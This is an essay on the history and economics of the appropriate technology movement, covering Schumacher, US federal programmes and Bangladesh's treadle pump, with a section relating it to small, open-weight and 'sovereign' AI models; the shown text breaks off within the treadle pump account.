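# Lessons from the appropriate technology movement for small and sovereign AI strategies

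## The appropriate technology movement and today's small and national AI programmes

Appropriate technology means tools that suit the income, skills, materials and institutions of the people who use them. Such tools are usually small and cheap, and local people can repair them. A movement formed around the idea in the late 1960s, largely in reaction to aid programmes that sent big factories and complicated machines from rich countries to poor ones. Its members designed or revived ox-carts, cookstoves, rainwater tanks and small water turbines, and by the early 1980s more than 1,000 organisations were doing this kind of work. Many have since closed, and others survive on much less money.

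Governments and aid donors now fund artificial intelligence for reasons similar to those behind the appropriate technology movement. A few companies, known as frontier laboratories, train the most capable general models, and customers can mostly only rent them. Several states and foundations have responded by funding models that are smaller, cheaper or better at local languages. Some of these programmes are called "sovereign AI", which in its full sense means AI that a state can keep using, inspect and change without permission from another state or a company. The movement faced similar problems of scale, funding and reputation, and enough time has passed to see how its projects ended.

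### From the spinning wheel to a thousand organisations

Mohandas Gandhi gave the movement much of its outlook. He urged Indians to make cloth at home with the charkha, a hand spinning wheel that stood for dignified work and freedom from colonial exploitation. The charkha later appeared on an early version of the Indian flag, as Jackie Brown and Philippe Mesly note in *Appropriate Measures*, their Real Life essay on the movement's rise and fall.

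The economist E. F. Schumacher turned this outlook into a development programme. Born in Germany, he worked for twenty years at Britain's National Coal Board, and according to *Between the ‘Hand-Loom’ and the ‘Samson Stripper’* (Leonard, 2022), he began to promote his ideas abroad during that period. Varma's *E. F. Schumacher* says he at first believed that large-scale technology could rescue industrial civilisation. Advisory work in Burma and then India changed his mind. In a 1975 article, *Intermediate Technology*, Schumacher recalled touring rural India at the prime minister's request and seeing a gap between village tools that kept people in misery and rich countries' machines that they could never afford. Officials in Delhi took his proposal for intermediate technology badly and accused him of wanting to withhold modern technology from Indians. Fifteen months later, India held a national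 conference on the subject.

Schumacher and a few colleagues founded the Intermediate Technology Development Group, now the charity Practical Action, in London in 1966 (1964 by Schumacher's account). They began with £100, his fee for a newspaper article, and a catalogue of small equipment that British firms still made. By 1975 the group had thirty paid staff and more than a thousand people working with it through universities, firms and fifteen advisory panels. One of its designs was a hand tool for bending the metal rim of an ox-cart wheel. It cost £7 and any village blacksmith could make it, while the cheapest modern equivalent cost £700 and needed electricity.

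Funding was a problem from the start. Donors readily paid for overseas projects, but Schumacher said that "what is extremely hard to finance is the thinking work at headquarters". Money that pays for an organisation itself rather than a specific project is usually called core funding. The group set up four companies, including a consultancy and a publisher, to earn some of this funding.

Schumacher's 1973 book *Small is Beautiful* made the idea of appropriate technology famous. Greene's *An Introduction to AT* (1978) reported on the movement near its height, a year after Schumacher had toured the United States to standing-room audiences and met President Carter. The World Bank, the International Labour Organization and the World Health Organization all opened appropriate technology departments, as Fressoli and Arond note in *Technology for Autonomy and Resistance*, their history of the South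 American movement.

### The cost of a workplace

In *Small is Beautiful*, Schumacher (1973) measured a technology by its equipment cost per workplace, the price of the tools and machines that give one more person a job. He called the traditional technology of a poor country, "symbolically speaking", a £1 technology and that of the rich countries a £1,000 technology. He proposed a £100 intermediate technology, which would produce far more than village tools and cost far less than modern industry.

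Schumacher's reasoning rests on how long a worker would take to save for a workplace. If a workplace costs *K* and a worker earns *Y* a year and saves one month's earnings annually, buying the workplace takes 12 × *K*/*Y* years. Schumacher estimated that *K* and *Y* were about equal in rich countries, so saving would take twelve years. Where a workplace costs ten years' income, it would take 120. Both ratios are round figures, but more precise ones would not change the conclusion that equipment nobody nearby could ever save for will not spread from the first factory to the next, however well the first one runs. Schumacher also held that such factories destroy traditional jobs faster than they create modern ones.

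Schumacher distinguished the size of a workplace from the cost of its equipment per worker. He warned that a small workshop with £2,000 of equipment per worker, his estimate for a typical modern workplace, was just as unsuitable as a large factory with the same cost per worker.

Nicholas Kaldor, a Cambridge economist, thought the scheme would waste capital. In a passage that Schumacher quoted, Kaldor supposed that ten times the capital per worker might bring twenty times the output per worker. On those figures, £100,000 could equip 1,000 workers at £100 each or 100 workers at £1,000 each, and the 100 would produce twice as much in total. Schumacher answered that modern equipment stands idle for much of the time in a district without transport, spare parts, managers or customers. This is a strong answer, because in Kaldor's example the modern plant loses its whole advantage at half capacity.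 Schumacher also denied that capital was a fixed stock to be shared out, since people without work could make some of it themselves, such as the wheelbarrows for an earth-moving job.

### Egg trays and minimum efficient scale

Schumacher's favourite illustration came from Zambia, where egg producers had run out of packaging. The group found that one multinational company, based in Copenhagen, made nearly all the world's egg trays. The company offered to build a factory in Lusaka. Zambia needed about a million trays a year, but the company's smallest machine made a million a month and cost £250,000, and its engineers considered anything smaller uneconomic.

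The group then had a young designer rework both the tray and the machine. A Scottish manufacturer put the new unit on sale, with 2% of the capacity of the smallest existing machine and at 2% of the cost. The remaining figures in this comparison follow from those Schumacher gave in *Intermediate Technology*.

| | Copenhagen company's smallest machine | The group's unit |
|---|---|---|
| Price | £250,000 | £5,000 |
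| Capacity per year | 12,000,000 trays | 240,000 trays |
| Equipment cost per tray of yearly capacity | 2.1p | 2.1p |
| Machines needed to supply Zambia | 1, idle eleven months in twelve | 5 |
| Equipment cost per tray that Zambia wanted in a year | 25p | 2.5p |

A production method's minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which its cost per unit is roughly at its lowest. For the Copenhagen machine, that was around a million trays a month, about twelve times what Zambia could use. The new unit lowered it to about 20,000 a month. Five of the new units would have cost a tenth as much as the one large machine and supplied trays for the same eggs.

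The comparison covers only equipment, leaving out paper, fuel and wages, which may well have been higher per tray with five small units. Its author also led the organisation that sold those units. Still, it shows that minimum efficient scale depends on the production method, not the product, so a new design can sometimes lower it. Schumacher gave similar figures for ammonia. A "package plant" making sixty tons a day cost about $30,000 per ton of daily capacity, compared with $50,000 for a conventional plant making a hundred tons a day. He conceded that some goods could be made only by highly sophisticated modern industry, but added that the poor seldom needed them urgently.

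### The economists' version

Schumacher left open why engineers so rarely designed small machines without being asked to. Economists later asked more broadly why poor countries produce so much less per worker than rich ones when they can import the same machines and read the same patents.

Basu and Weil (1998), in *Appropriate Technology and Growth*, assumed that each technique is specific to a particular combination of inputs, so improving a highly automated loom does not improve a hand loom. In their model, a country with little capital per worker gains nothing from advances in capital-heavy methods until it has accumulated enough capital to use them. Technology therefore spreads slowly even if knowledge travels instantly and adoption costs nothing.

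Acemoglu and Zilibotti (2001), in *Productivity Differences*, put skills in the place of capital. Their companies invent some machines for skilled workers and others for unskilled workers, and they invent for the customers who will pay, most of whom live in rich countries with many skilled workers. Apart from a constant and the price of capital, a country's output in their model is

*Y* = (√(*N*<sub>L</sub>*L*) + √(*N*<sub>H</sub>*ZH*))²

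where *L* and *H* are the numbers of unskilled and skilled workers, *N*<sub>L</sub> and *N*<sub>H</sub> are the numbers of machine types invented for each group, and *Z* is the extra productivity of a skilled worker. An invented case makes the effect visible. Let *Z* be 1, and let a rich country have 80 skilled and 20 unskilled workers and a poor one the reverse. If inventors supply eight machine types for skilled workers and two for unskilled, output is 1,000 in the rich country and 640 in the poor one. Reverse the mix of machines and the poor country produces 1,000. Nobody kept a secret or charged more for a machine. The poor country loses more than a third of its potential output because the inventors had someone else in mind.

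Acemoglu and Zilibotti described how the American firm Cummins helped set up production of the same truck engine in Japan and India in the early 1960s. The Japanese plant soon matched American quality and cost. The Indian plant's costs were 3.5 to 4.1 times the American level, apparently because it lacked workers who could convert the drawings and techniques. Acemoglu and Zilibotti also compared 27 manufacturing industries in 22 countries. Productivity in poor countries averaged 30% of the American level in the nine most skill-intensive industries and 22% in the nine least skill-intensive. A simple shortage of advanced technology would have produced the opposite pattern. In a rough calibration, a standard model predicted that workers in poor countries would produce 41% as much as Americans. A model in which technology is mismatched to workers' skills predicted 28%, and the actual figure was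 21%.

Farming allows a more direct test, because crop pests and diseases differ from place to place, and a seed that resists the pests of the American Midwest may do little for a farmer who faces different ones. Moscona and Sastry (2025), in *Inappropriate Technology*, combined data on new plant varieties, patents and farm output with data on where the world's crop pests and pathogens live. They found that research concentrated on the conditions of the leading countries. A chart from an earlier version of the study, included in a presentation by Verhoogen (2022), shows that inventors had an average of 1.7 patents for each pest or pathogen present in their own country and 0.1 for each one absent from it. Countries with a greater ecological mismatch with the leading countries took up fewer of the new varieties and produced less. Using a model, Moscona and Sastry estimated that this mismatch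 explains 15–20% of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries.

### Rival accounts of the decline

*The Death of Appropriate Technology I* (Polak, 2010) reports that by 2010 the German exchange GATE and the Dutch organisation TOOL had stopped work, and Appropriate Technology International in the United States had lost its funding from Congress. Paul Polak, whose organisation sold foot-powered irrigation pumps to small farmers, blamed the movement's designers. He called them "well-intentioned tinkerers" who did not design for a market. He once asked an engineer the price of a new three-in-one farm implement for Africa, and the engineer did not know. The implement was too expensive for small farmers, relied on donor subsidies and failed after millions of dollars had been spent on it. As far as Polak knew, only a handful of the movement's tools had reached more than 10,000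 people.

The American historian Carroll Pursell explained the movement's decline politically, an account in which the quality of the tools mattered less than the loss of their sponsors. Appropriate technology in the United States had depended on sympathetic officials and public grants, most of which disappeared under President Reagan. Fressoli and Arond cite Pursell when they describe how market-based ideas of development displaced the movement's own in the 1980s.

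Frances Stewart, a British development economist, traced the problem to ordinary economic policy. Governments in poor countries often gave large firms cheap credit, low import duties on machinery and tariff protection for their products, while small workshops borrowed from moneylenders and paid full price for their tools. Such policies can make a big imported machine cheaper for its owner even when it costs the country more, and improving the design of small tools will not change that. Schumacher complained that aid donors' procedures also favoured large projects with the newest technology. Stewart also doubted that a suitable small method always existed. In Verhoogen's summary, she held that most industries offer only a few techniques, and that firms choosing a simpler one often end up making a different, lower-quality product.

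David Dickson, a British science journalist, thought the movement had misunderstood what technology is. Dickson (1981) argued in *The Politics of Alternative Technology* that machines and the terms of their sale embody relations of power, so changing the machine leaves those relations in place. He pointed out how easily the World Bank and large multinational companies had adopted the vocabulary of appropriate technology without giving up any control. The American political theorist Langdon Winner similarly criticized activists who expected a better tool to win by example. Evidence from village biogas plants in India, which turn cattle dung into cooking fuel, supports this argument. Willoughby (1990) reports in *Technology Choice* that A. K. N. Reddy and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore found that where a few families held most of the land, the smaller plants widened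 the gap between landowners and poor peasants. Larger plants under cooperative ownership would have done more for the poor.

Some people did not want the tools, or did not want their country to be the sort that received them. Greene mentions a Soviet paper, handed out at an international conference, that called appropriate technology a western trick to keep poor countries from developing. Fressoli and Arond write that some South American elites, including scientists, suspected it meant "second-class" development. Schumacher dismissed such objections as coming from people who were not themselves in need. He was perhaps too quick to do so, since those people often decided what a ministry would buy.

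Another possibility, which follows from Kaldor's objection, is that conventional technology was better value or became so. Much of the movement's appeal in rich countries had come from expensive oil, and oil prices fell steeply in the mid-1980s. Engines, grid electricity and factory goods kept getting cheaper or reaching more people.

A single project can fit several of these accounts, but they lead to different expectations. On Polak's account, tools that people bought at full price should have outlived the aid that launched them. Pursell's implies that programmes fell when governments changed, whether their tools were good or bad. If Stewart was right, small producers should have done well wherever they could borrow and sell on the same terms as large ones. If price was decisive, even a well-designed and popular tool should have lost its users once something more convenient arrived. Part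 of the apparent decline was also a change of name. In South America, according to Fressoli and Arond, the movement's people and methods passed into agroecology and, in Brazil, into a network that works for "social technology".

### Small models and open weights

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before, using a very large set of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. Pretraining, the expensive first stage, may take thousands of processors weeks or months to process a huge body of text, correcting the parameters each time the predictions are wrong. Fine-tuning is further, much cheaper training that adapts an existing model to a language or a task. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and its cost grows with use.

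Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with the right equipment can download and run the model. Such a model has open weights, even if its training data and code remain secret.

There is no agreed size below which a model counts as small. *Language Models for Materials Discovery and Sustainability* (2025) uses the term for models with millions to a few billion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions in a typical large model, but it also counts a model with 8 billion as small. *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (2024) defines a model as small only relative to another model. In practice, a small model is one that can run on one or a few processors, or on a laptop or phone. Each parameter takes up between half a byte and two bytes of memory, depending on its precision, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 to 16 gigabytes,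 which fits on a good laptop. A model with 500 billion needs at least 250 gigabytes, which requires several specialised processors working together.

Developers can design a model to be small from the start or compress a large one. The difference matters to anyone who wants independence, because a compressed model exists only if someone has already paid to train the larger one. Schumacher warned that a small workshop can still be expensive. Similarly, a small model may be cheap to run but still leave its users dependent on a frontier laboratory.

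Pretraining has the same problem of scale as egg trays in Zambia. A developer pays for it once, whether the model serves a thousand people or a hundred million, so the cost per answer is higher in a country with few users. Open weights let a second country use the trained model without paying for pretraining again, an option Zambia did not have. But they do not remove the kind of mismatch that Moscona and Sastry measured in seeds. A model trained mostly on English text will usually serve an English speaker better than a speaker of Khmer or Wolof, even if its weights are open. How much fine-tuning can reduce this gap, and at what cost, depends on the language and the model.

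### Three aims inside "sovereign AI"

Officials use the word "sovereign" for at least three aims, and a programme can achieve one without the others. Secure access means the country can keep using a service even if a foreign company withdraws it, raises its price or comes under orders from its own government. Control means the power to inspect a model, change it and decide what it may do with citizens' data. Fit means the model works well in the country's languages and reflects some knowledge of its laws and customs.

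| Arrangement | Secure access | Control | Fit to local languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent a frontier laboratory's model | Ends when the company or its government says so | Slight; the company sets the rules and can replace the model | Whatever the company has trained for; often weakest in small languages |
| Run a foreign open-weight model on national computers | Lasts as long as the computers; improvements depend on the developer | Officials can restrict or alter the model but often cannot see its training data | The same as the developer's |
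| Fine-tune that model on local text | The same | Somewhat more | Better, within limits that pretraining has set |
| Pretrain a national model | Survives a foreign developer's withdrawal, but most countries still import the processors | Greatest, over data and design alike | Depends on how much good local text exists |

The arrangement in the first row resembles the "black box" agreements that Dickson described in 1981, under which a country receives a technology without learning how it works. The approach in the last row does not guarantee the best result for citizens, because a government that pretrains its own model on too little text may gain control of one that serves them worse than a model it could have rented.

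A few writers have already applied the movement's ideas to AI. *On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence* (2025) borrows Schumacher's title as a policy principle, arguing that larger systems do more environmental damage. It favours light systems that do one job well, such as saving water or spotting bicycles in images. Acemoglu (2022), whose work with Zilibotti concerned factory machines, has extended the worry about mismatch to AI. He thinks AI is strengthening an existing tendency of American technology to replace labour. That tendency suits poor countries badly, since labour is what they have most of. Brown and Mesly, writing in *Real Life*, discuss highly centralised digital technology more generally and see the movement as both a model and a warning. They ask why a debate about social and environmental problems should begin with the choice of tools at all.

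## Federal funding of appropriate technology in the United States

The United States is the most direct test of Carroll Pursell's view that the movement declined because it lost its political sponsors. Congress began funding appropriate technology in the mid-1970s, and much of the money stopped soon after Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981. *RAIN*, a movement magazine published in Oregon, reported in *A.T. Developments* (1976) that the first sums were $3 million for a national center to help low-income Americans and $20 million for intermediate technology in the foreign aid programme. A programme of small energy grants followed in 1977.

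### The National Center for Appropriate Technology

After the oil embargo of 1973–74, the Community Services Administration, the federal anti-poverty agency, paid local groups called Community Action Agencies to insulate poor people's homes. Few of these groups knew how, according to the National Center for Appropriate Technology's (NCAT) own history. Jerry Plunkett, who was developing a coal research institute in Butte, persuaded Montana senator Mike Mansfield to support a center that would work out cheap methods for them. In September 1976 the anti-poverty agency approved a grant of $3,086,546 for fiscal year 1977, and NCAT's staff moved into an empty hospital on Butte's old poor farm.

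By 1981 NCAT had funded 370 demonstration projects, held more than 50 workshops and published over 100 guides. NCAT's *Our History*, a more recent account, puts the total at about 360 grants worth $2.7 million, an average of about $7,500 each. One grant paid for solar collectors and a storage tank at a tribal fish hatchery in Nevada. These figures do not show how many poor households used the equipment or what it saved them.

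Tom Bender, who had sat on NCAT's planning committee, attacked it in RAIN (1978) while Jimmy Carter was still president. The anti-poverty agency was releasing the money month by month without approving the year's budget, and a board drawn largely from the agency's own network insisted on approving all but the smallest grants. NCAT had about 50 staff, although the committee had recommended five to seven. Bender thought the two technical guides he had seen were almost worthless. He also complained that NCAT had hired someone to explore homemade windmills who apparently did not know that several groups had already tried and abandoned them. Groups outside the Community Action network needed the local agency's approval to apply for a grant. Bender believed this drove away independent applicants and partly explained why no other funder had come forward. He was not neutral, because he had lost an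 argument over who would control NCAT, but he was right to worry about its dependence on one funder.

In 1981 the Reagan administration closed the Community Services Administration, and NCAT's staff fell from over 100 to five. NCAT recovered by taking on contract work. In 1983 the Department of Energy, which was shutting down its own small grants programme, hired NCAT to evaluate 2,200 of the programme's thousands of reports, advise the inventors and write 13 publications based on the most useful results. NCAT had gone from funding other people's projects as a grantee to delivering specified work as a contractor, and according to its history "a low-income focus became harder to maintain".

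When that contract ran out, the staff designed a free telephone advice service on energy, which the Energy Department funded from 1984 to 1994. Callers included homeowners, local governments, inventors and small businesses. NCAT also sold energy monitoring to electricity companies. Its longest-lasting programme was Appropriate Technology Transfer for Rural Areas, or ATTRA, an advice service for farmers who wanted to use fewer chemicals, conserve soil and water, or diversify. The staff developed the idea for two years before proposing it to Congress, and the Department of Agriculture began funding it in 1987. ATTRA eventually answered about 30,000 inquiries a year and is still one of the main parts of NCAT's work.

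NCAT continued to work on poverty, but poor people went from being its whole purpose to being one of several groups it served. In 1985 it surveyed insulation in mobile homes, which housed some four million low- or moderate-income families, and since 1988 it has run an information service for officials who help poor households with their energy bills. Later farm projects trained low-income Hispanic farmers. But the original NCAT accepted only technologies suited to low-income communities, while any rancher could call ATTRA.

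### The Energy Department's small grants

In 1977 Congress told the Department of Energy to fund individuals, small businesses and non-profit organisations developing renewable energy systems. A pilot in four western states and the Pacific territories drew more than 1,000 proposals totalling over $21 million, according to RAIN's *D.O.E.-A.T. Grants Program* (1978), and the planned grants ranged from under $10,000 to $50,000. The national programme began in 1979. Its rules, *10 CFR Part 470*, covered eligibility, selection, cost sharing and the dissemination of results. In its first year the department spent $8 million on 584 projects, an average of about $14,000 each. Grantees built wood stoves, solar collectors, small wind systems and digesters that make gas from waste.

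The department's small-technology office paid Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory to estimate the energy saved. Lucarelli, Kessel and colleagues (1981), in *An Analysis of the Energy Impacts of the DOE Appropriate Energy Technology*, picked 57 of the 584 projects and calculated two quantities for each. Direct savings were the fossil fuel that the funded system would replace over its working life. Indirect savings were the fuel that copies of it would replace. The researchers normally counted copies only if the system would pay for itself and the grantee had reasonable plans to sell or publicise it. They then scaled up the result by the amount of grant money:

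*S* = $8 million × Σ(*D* + *I*) / Σ*f*

Here *S* is the programme's total saving, *D* and *I* are the direct and indirect savings of each project in the sample, and *f* is that project's grant. The calculated saving was equivalent to 22.5 million barrels of oil over the systems' lifetimes, or about 1.1 million a year. Federal funding came to 36 cents per barrel saved.

The estimate is very uncertain. Projects differed so much that the 90% confidence interval ran from 3.9 to 41.8 million barrels. Lucarelli and colleagues had also chosen the projects by judgement, before the department asked for a national figure, and they warned that the sample might be biased. A large share of the total came from copies that nobody had yet built, and the 36-cent figure excludes what buyers would pay for them. There was a little evidence of copying, since four of the 57 projects had already produced some indirect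 savings, even though their systems did not pay for themselves.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, thought the programme could help small energy technologies overcome barriers to their use but was badly run. In *Ineffective Management of the Appropriate Technology Small Grants Program* (1981), it reported that grantees got little technical help, that the department had coordinated the programme poorly with related federal work, and that officials applied the selection criteria inconsistently. GAO also told the department to find an effective way to get results to potential users. In *Appropriate-Technology Small-Grants Program, Chicago Operations Office*, the department's own inspectors wanted officials to check what grantees had spent before paying them.

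These criticisms help explain why a device that worked might still get no further than testing. Grants paid for building and testing, often with no plan for what came next. Lucarelli and colleagues suggested asking every applicant for such a plan, holding grantees more firmly to their original proposals, and giving promising projects more money early on.

The department hired a consultancy, Cardinal Management Associates, to gather evidence on the products, businesses and jobs that the grants had created and why some had failed. The resulting *Appropriate Technology Small Grants Program evaluation* came too late to affect the programme. Washington State received 94 grants in funding rounds that ended in 1981, and the programme officially closed on 30 September 1984, according to the Washington State Energy Office's *Appropriate technology small grants program in Washington State*.

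### Appropriate Technology International

Congress wrote appropriate technology into foreign aid law in December 1975. The U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) proposed a private non-profit organisation to do part of the work, and Appropriate Technology International (ATI) opened in 1978 with annual grants from the agency. ATI was supposed to fund local groups in poor countries and advise USAID's country offices. That same year, Congress replaced the law's original provision, which had authorised $20 million for intermediate technology, with one telling the president to place special emphasis on small, labour-using technologies (U.S. Code, 2020).

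GAO's *Use Of A Capital Saving Technology Approach In AID's Development Assistance Program* (1984) audited AID's work on what the agency called "capital saving technology". It reports that by 30 September 1983 ATI had received $23.7 million and had provided over $11 million in financial and technical help through more than 200 grants. Auditors visited missions in Botswana, Burundi, Ecuador, Indonesia, Panama and Thailand in the second half of 1983. Some officials at four of the six missions had never heard of ATI, and the auditors concluded that the missions had gained no real benefit from it.

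Many staff also did not know that the agency still promoted this kind of technology. The agency had told Congress that such projects would take about $158 million of its $1.3 billion in development assistance for 1984. GAO found that many of the projects it examined met only one or two parts of the agency's definition, such as involving the local community in planning. Whether a mission used the approach depended mostly on its staff. In Ecuador, for example, several officials knew it from their time in the Peace Corps.

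By then the agency's leaders were stressing four newer priorities: policy talks with governments, private enterprise, technology transfer and stronger institutions. Staff in Washington and abroad feared that the emphasis on private enterprise would push small-scale technology aside. The agency replied that private firms choose the most efficient mix of capital and labour anyway. Some staff agreed that the two aims were compatible in principle but said the leaders were not presenting them that way. No office was responsible for small-scale technology, and some officials thought it would survive in the agency only if Congress kept asking about it.

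ATI's distance from the agency was partly deliberate, because Congress had asked for a private effort. The agency's manager for ATI said that ATI had been acting independently and had not always kept the agency informed. A 1982 agency review judged ATI reasonably successful at strengthening the groups it funded, spreading technologies and influencing policy, but less successful at sharing what it had learned. The evaluation *Promoting appropriate technological change in small-scale enterprises* (1986) credits ATI with major progress despite some remaining weaknesses.

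In September 1983 the agency agreed to give ATI $16.5 million over three years, on condition that the two worked more closely. That was $5.5 million a year, up from an average of about $4.7 million, but roughly level after inflation. *The Organizational Process of Integrating Gender into Development Planning* (Ollilainen 1992), a master's thesis based partly on interviews at ATI, reports that the agency's funding had been falling since the early 1980s, although given the 1983 agreement the steepest cuts probably came later. In May 1992 the agency was still ATI's main funder, but its contact person for ATI said it planned eventually to stop funding ATI altogether. Ollilainen did not check this with more senior officials.

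Ollilainen also describes how ATI tried to manage with less core funding. It was planning a $5.8 million programme to bring simple biotechnology, such as potato plants grown from tissue culture, to small farmers in Asia. It had put in about $300,000 and hoped for $1.65 million from the agency, which would require matching money from other sources. It still had to find $3 million from other donors. ATI had dissolved the committee of staff and outside experts that reviewed its projects, because private donors now sent their own experts. An earlier project in Thailand, which produced fertiliser from algae, had stopped in 1991. The agency had withdrawn after a change in the Thai government, and ATI had to leave too.

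Paul Polak reported that ATI had lost its Congressional funding by 2010. By then it had already changed its name to EnterpriseWorks and found other backers. SourceWatch's *EnterpriseWorks Worldwide* lists the Shell Foundation, Citigroup and the Danish aid agency among them. In 2005 it merged with VITA, another technical assistance charity, and it later became a division of the aid charity Relief International. The Clean Cooking Alliance's *Relief International/EnterpriseWorks* reports that the division has promoted charcoal stoves in Ghana by linking trained manufacturers with shops.

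### Weak results and changes of government

NCAT lost its grant in 1981 mostly for political reasons. The administration abolished the whole anti-poverty agency, of which NCAT was a tiny part, so a better record would probably not have saved the grant. Bender's criticisms were three years old by then and had not led to a loss of funding. The small grants ended in a similar way. GAO had recommended better management, and the grants' results were evaluated only after the last round. High Country News, a newspaper covering the American West, wrote that Reagan had made it clear soon after taking office that alternative energy and conservation would not be part of his energy policy.

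However, Bender and GAO found real faults in the programmes, and GAO's criticisms had little to do with the new government's aims. After four years NCAT had projects, workshops and guides to show, and the Energy Department had an estimate that relied heavily on projects being copied in the future. Supporters had little proof of lasting use to offer an administration that was looking for savings.

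ATI's history fits Pursell's account less well. Reagan's aid officials renewed its grant in 1983, and the decline that Ollilainen recorded in 1992 had continued under presidents of the same party. Reagan's Energy Department had also rescued NCAT, and his Department of Agriculture paid for ATTRA. Having something that current officials wanted mattered more in these cases. In the early 1980s officials wanted "technology transfer", and NCAT could offer to sort and publish the results of research the government had already funded.

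Good results did little to protect the approach inside the aid agency. In Thailand, $0.5 million of an agency energy project went to planting fast-growing trees for cooking fuel on government land. The Thai government repealed a law against harvesting them and planned to spend $50 million on more village woodlots. Even so, agency staff told GAO they did not know how important their leaders considered this kind of work.

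### The risk of a single sponsor

Each of the three programmes got most of its money from one government department or agency, and Congress decided on that money every year. Suppose a sponsor has a 90% chance of renewing its support each year and never returns once it has left. An organisation with one such sponsor has a 35% chance of still having it after ten years. With two sponsors, either of which could keep a small staff going, the chance of still having at least one rises to 58% if their decisions are independent. Two departments under the same president do not decide independently. NCAT's closest alternative to the anti-poverty agency was the Energy Department, which was dismantling its own small grants programme at the same time.

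The sponsor also influenced who else might support each programme. NCAT's rules favoured Community Action Agencies, so other groups in the movement had less reason to defend it. The Energy Department's grantees usually received one payment for one device and had little at stake in the next round of grants. ATI's users lived abroad and could not vote in American elections, and the aid agency officials best placed to defend it often did not know it existed.

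ATTRA was better placed because farmers and ranchers across the country called it regularly, and many of them could complain to their own member of Congress. NCAT had also taken the proposal for the service to Congress. These advantages probably helped ATTRA last, but heavy use did not guarantee survival. NCAT's energy advice line closed in 1994 after answering more than 80,000 requests in ten years.

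## The treadle pump in Bangladesh

The American programmes depended on grants. In Bangladesh, Paul Polak's organisation, International Development Enterprises (IDE), wanted farmers to pay for treadle pumps themselves, so that the technology could continue after the aid ended. These foot-powered pumps water small fields in the dry season. Bangladeshis had bought roughly 1.3 million of them by 2000, but by 2021 few farmers still irrigated with one.

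### How the pump works

The operator stands on two long treadles and shifts weight from foot to foot, as if climbing stairs. Each treadle moves a piston in a metal cylinder. When a piston rises, air pressure pushes groundwater up a pipe into the cylinder, and a valve stops the water from running back. One piston rises while the other falls, so the water keeps moving. In a pump with one cylinder, the water stops between strokes, and the operator wastes effort getting it moving again.

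Air pressure can raise water only about 7 metres in practice, and a pump's output falls well before that. *Pedaling out of Poverty* (Shah, Alam and colleagues, International Water Management Institute, 2000) cites a test in which an operator working at a comfortable pace raised 50–55 litres a minute from 3 metres down but only 18 from 5 metres. Most people pedal for no more than 30 to 40 minutes at a stretch, so one pump can water about 0.28 hectares at most. Even with these limits, the pump suited the river plains of Bangladesh and eastern India, where groundwater lay 1.5 to 3.5 metres down and many farms were tiny.

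Gunnar Barnes, a Norwegian engineer, designed the pump around 1979 for Rangpur Dinajpur Rural Service, a charity in north-western Bangladesh. He built on the idea of a local workshop owner, Mr Dev, whose cement pump had not worked well. Barnes and his colleagues wanted the new pump to cost no more than a sack of rice.

### Why $25 mattered

A treadle pump and its well cost $20–26 in 2000, according to the Water and Sanitation Program's *The Treadle Pump Story* (2000). About two-thirds of that paid for the well, a narrow pipe that drillers sank by hand. A swing basket cost $2 and a traditional scoop $10–15, but both were much less efficient. The next most expensive option was a cast-iron hand pump at $60–70. The cheapest diesel pump cost about $500 when IDE started work in 1984.

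Schumacher judged whether a tool was affordable by how long a worker had to save for it. Average income in Bangladesh was about $360 a year in 2000. Someone who saved one month's earnings a year could buy a $25 pump in ten months, but a $500 engine would take almost 17 years. Farmers without either could buy water from a neighbour with a diesel pump. Heierli (2000), in *Poverty Alleviation as a Business*, recalled a 1980 evaluation that found engine owners had become "water lords" and some of their customers had eventually had to sell their land. Heierli had run the Swiss aid agency's programme in Bangladesh, which paid for much of IDE's work.

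Even a dollar or two affected what farmers bought. A 1993 survey that Shah and colleagues cite found that more than half of all sales were of pumps costing $3 or less without the well, and fewer than 5% were of pumps costing $7 or more. The cheapest pumps lasted a year or two, and the best lasted five to seven. IDE had promoted only good pumps and was surprised when buyers preferred flimsy ones. Polak later decided the buyers were right, since a farmer short of cash could earn back the price of a weak pump in a season and buy a better one with the profit. IDE also found that a narrower well pipe made pedalling easier and cut the installed price by about 20%.

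### What a farmer earned

Shah and colleagues cite a 1991 estimate that the pump added $120–440 per hectare to a Bangladeshi farmer's net income from one crop. On 0.28 hectares, that comes to $34–123 in a season, for an outlay of about $25. In the 1991 survey, 93% of the 151 farmers had recovered their money within one season.

These estimates treat the family's labour as free. A family can pump enough water for 0.2 hectares of vegetables in two to three hours, according to van Steenbergen (2003), in *Creating Markets with the Poor*. If it pumps every day for a 100-day season, or 200–300 hours, and earns an extra $100, it makes 25 to 38 cents an hour in the first season, after paying $25 for the pump, and 33 to 50 cents an hour in the next. Counting the time spent planting, weeding and selling would lower these figures.

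Some families did much better by working much harder. Abdul Rahim of Morjal village grew aubergines on 0.13 hectares of former wasteland. Two men took turns to pedal for 10 to 12 hours a day over six or seven months. Shah and colleagues expected him to sell the crop for $1,600 after spending $350 on inputs and using 400 days of mostly family labour, or about $3 per day of labour. They presented him as an example of the best the pump could do.

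### Who bought it

In 1998 Shah and colleagues surveyed about 2,400 households in Bangladesh, eastern India and lowland Nepal, 300 of which had bought a treadle pump. They compared the buyers with owners of diesel pumps, farmers with no pump and people with no land. Only two of the villages surveyed were in Bangladesh. IDE and the Swiss aid agency supported the research.

Treadle pump buyers were usually poor but seldom the poorest. In most places they owned less land than diesel pump owners but more than farmers without a pump. The exception was a Bangladeshi village where people had used the treadle pump for over ten years. Its owners there had less land than either group, because many early buyers had switched to diesel pumps or to buying water, while poorer neighbours had taken up the treadle pump a few years later and kept it.

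Treadle pump owners in that village harvested about 1.6 times as much dry-season rice per hectare as diesel pump owners. Shah and colleagues thought the main reason was that a family can pedal enough water for only a small plot, so it puts most of its fertiliser and labour there. Elsewhere the gains came mostly from vegetables, which were risky. In North Bengal, in India, so many pump owners planted cabbages that the price fell below one US cent a kilogram, and many fed their crop to livestock.

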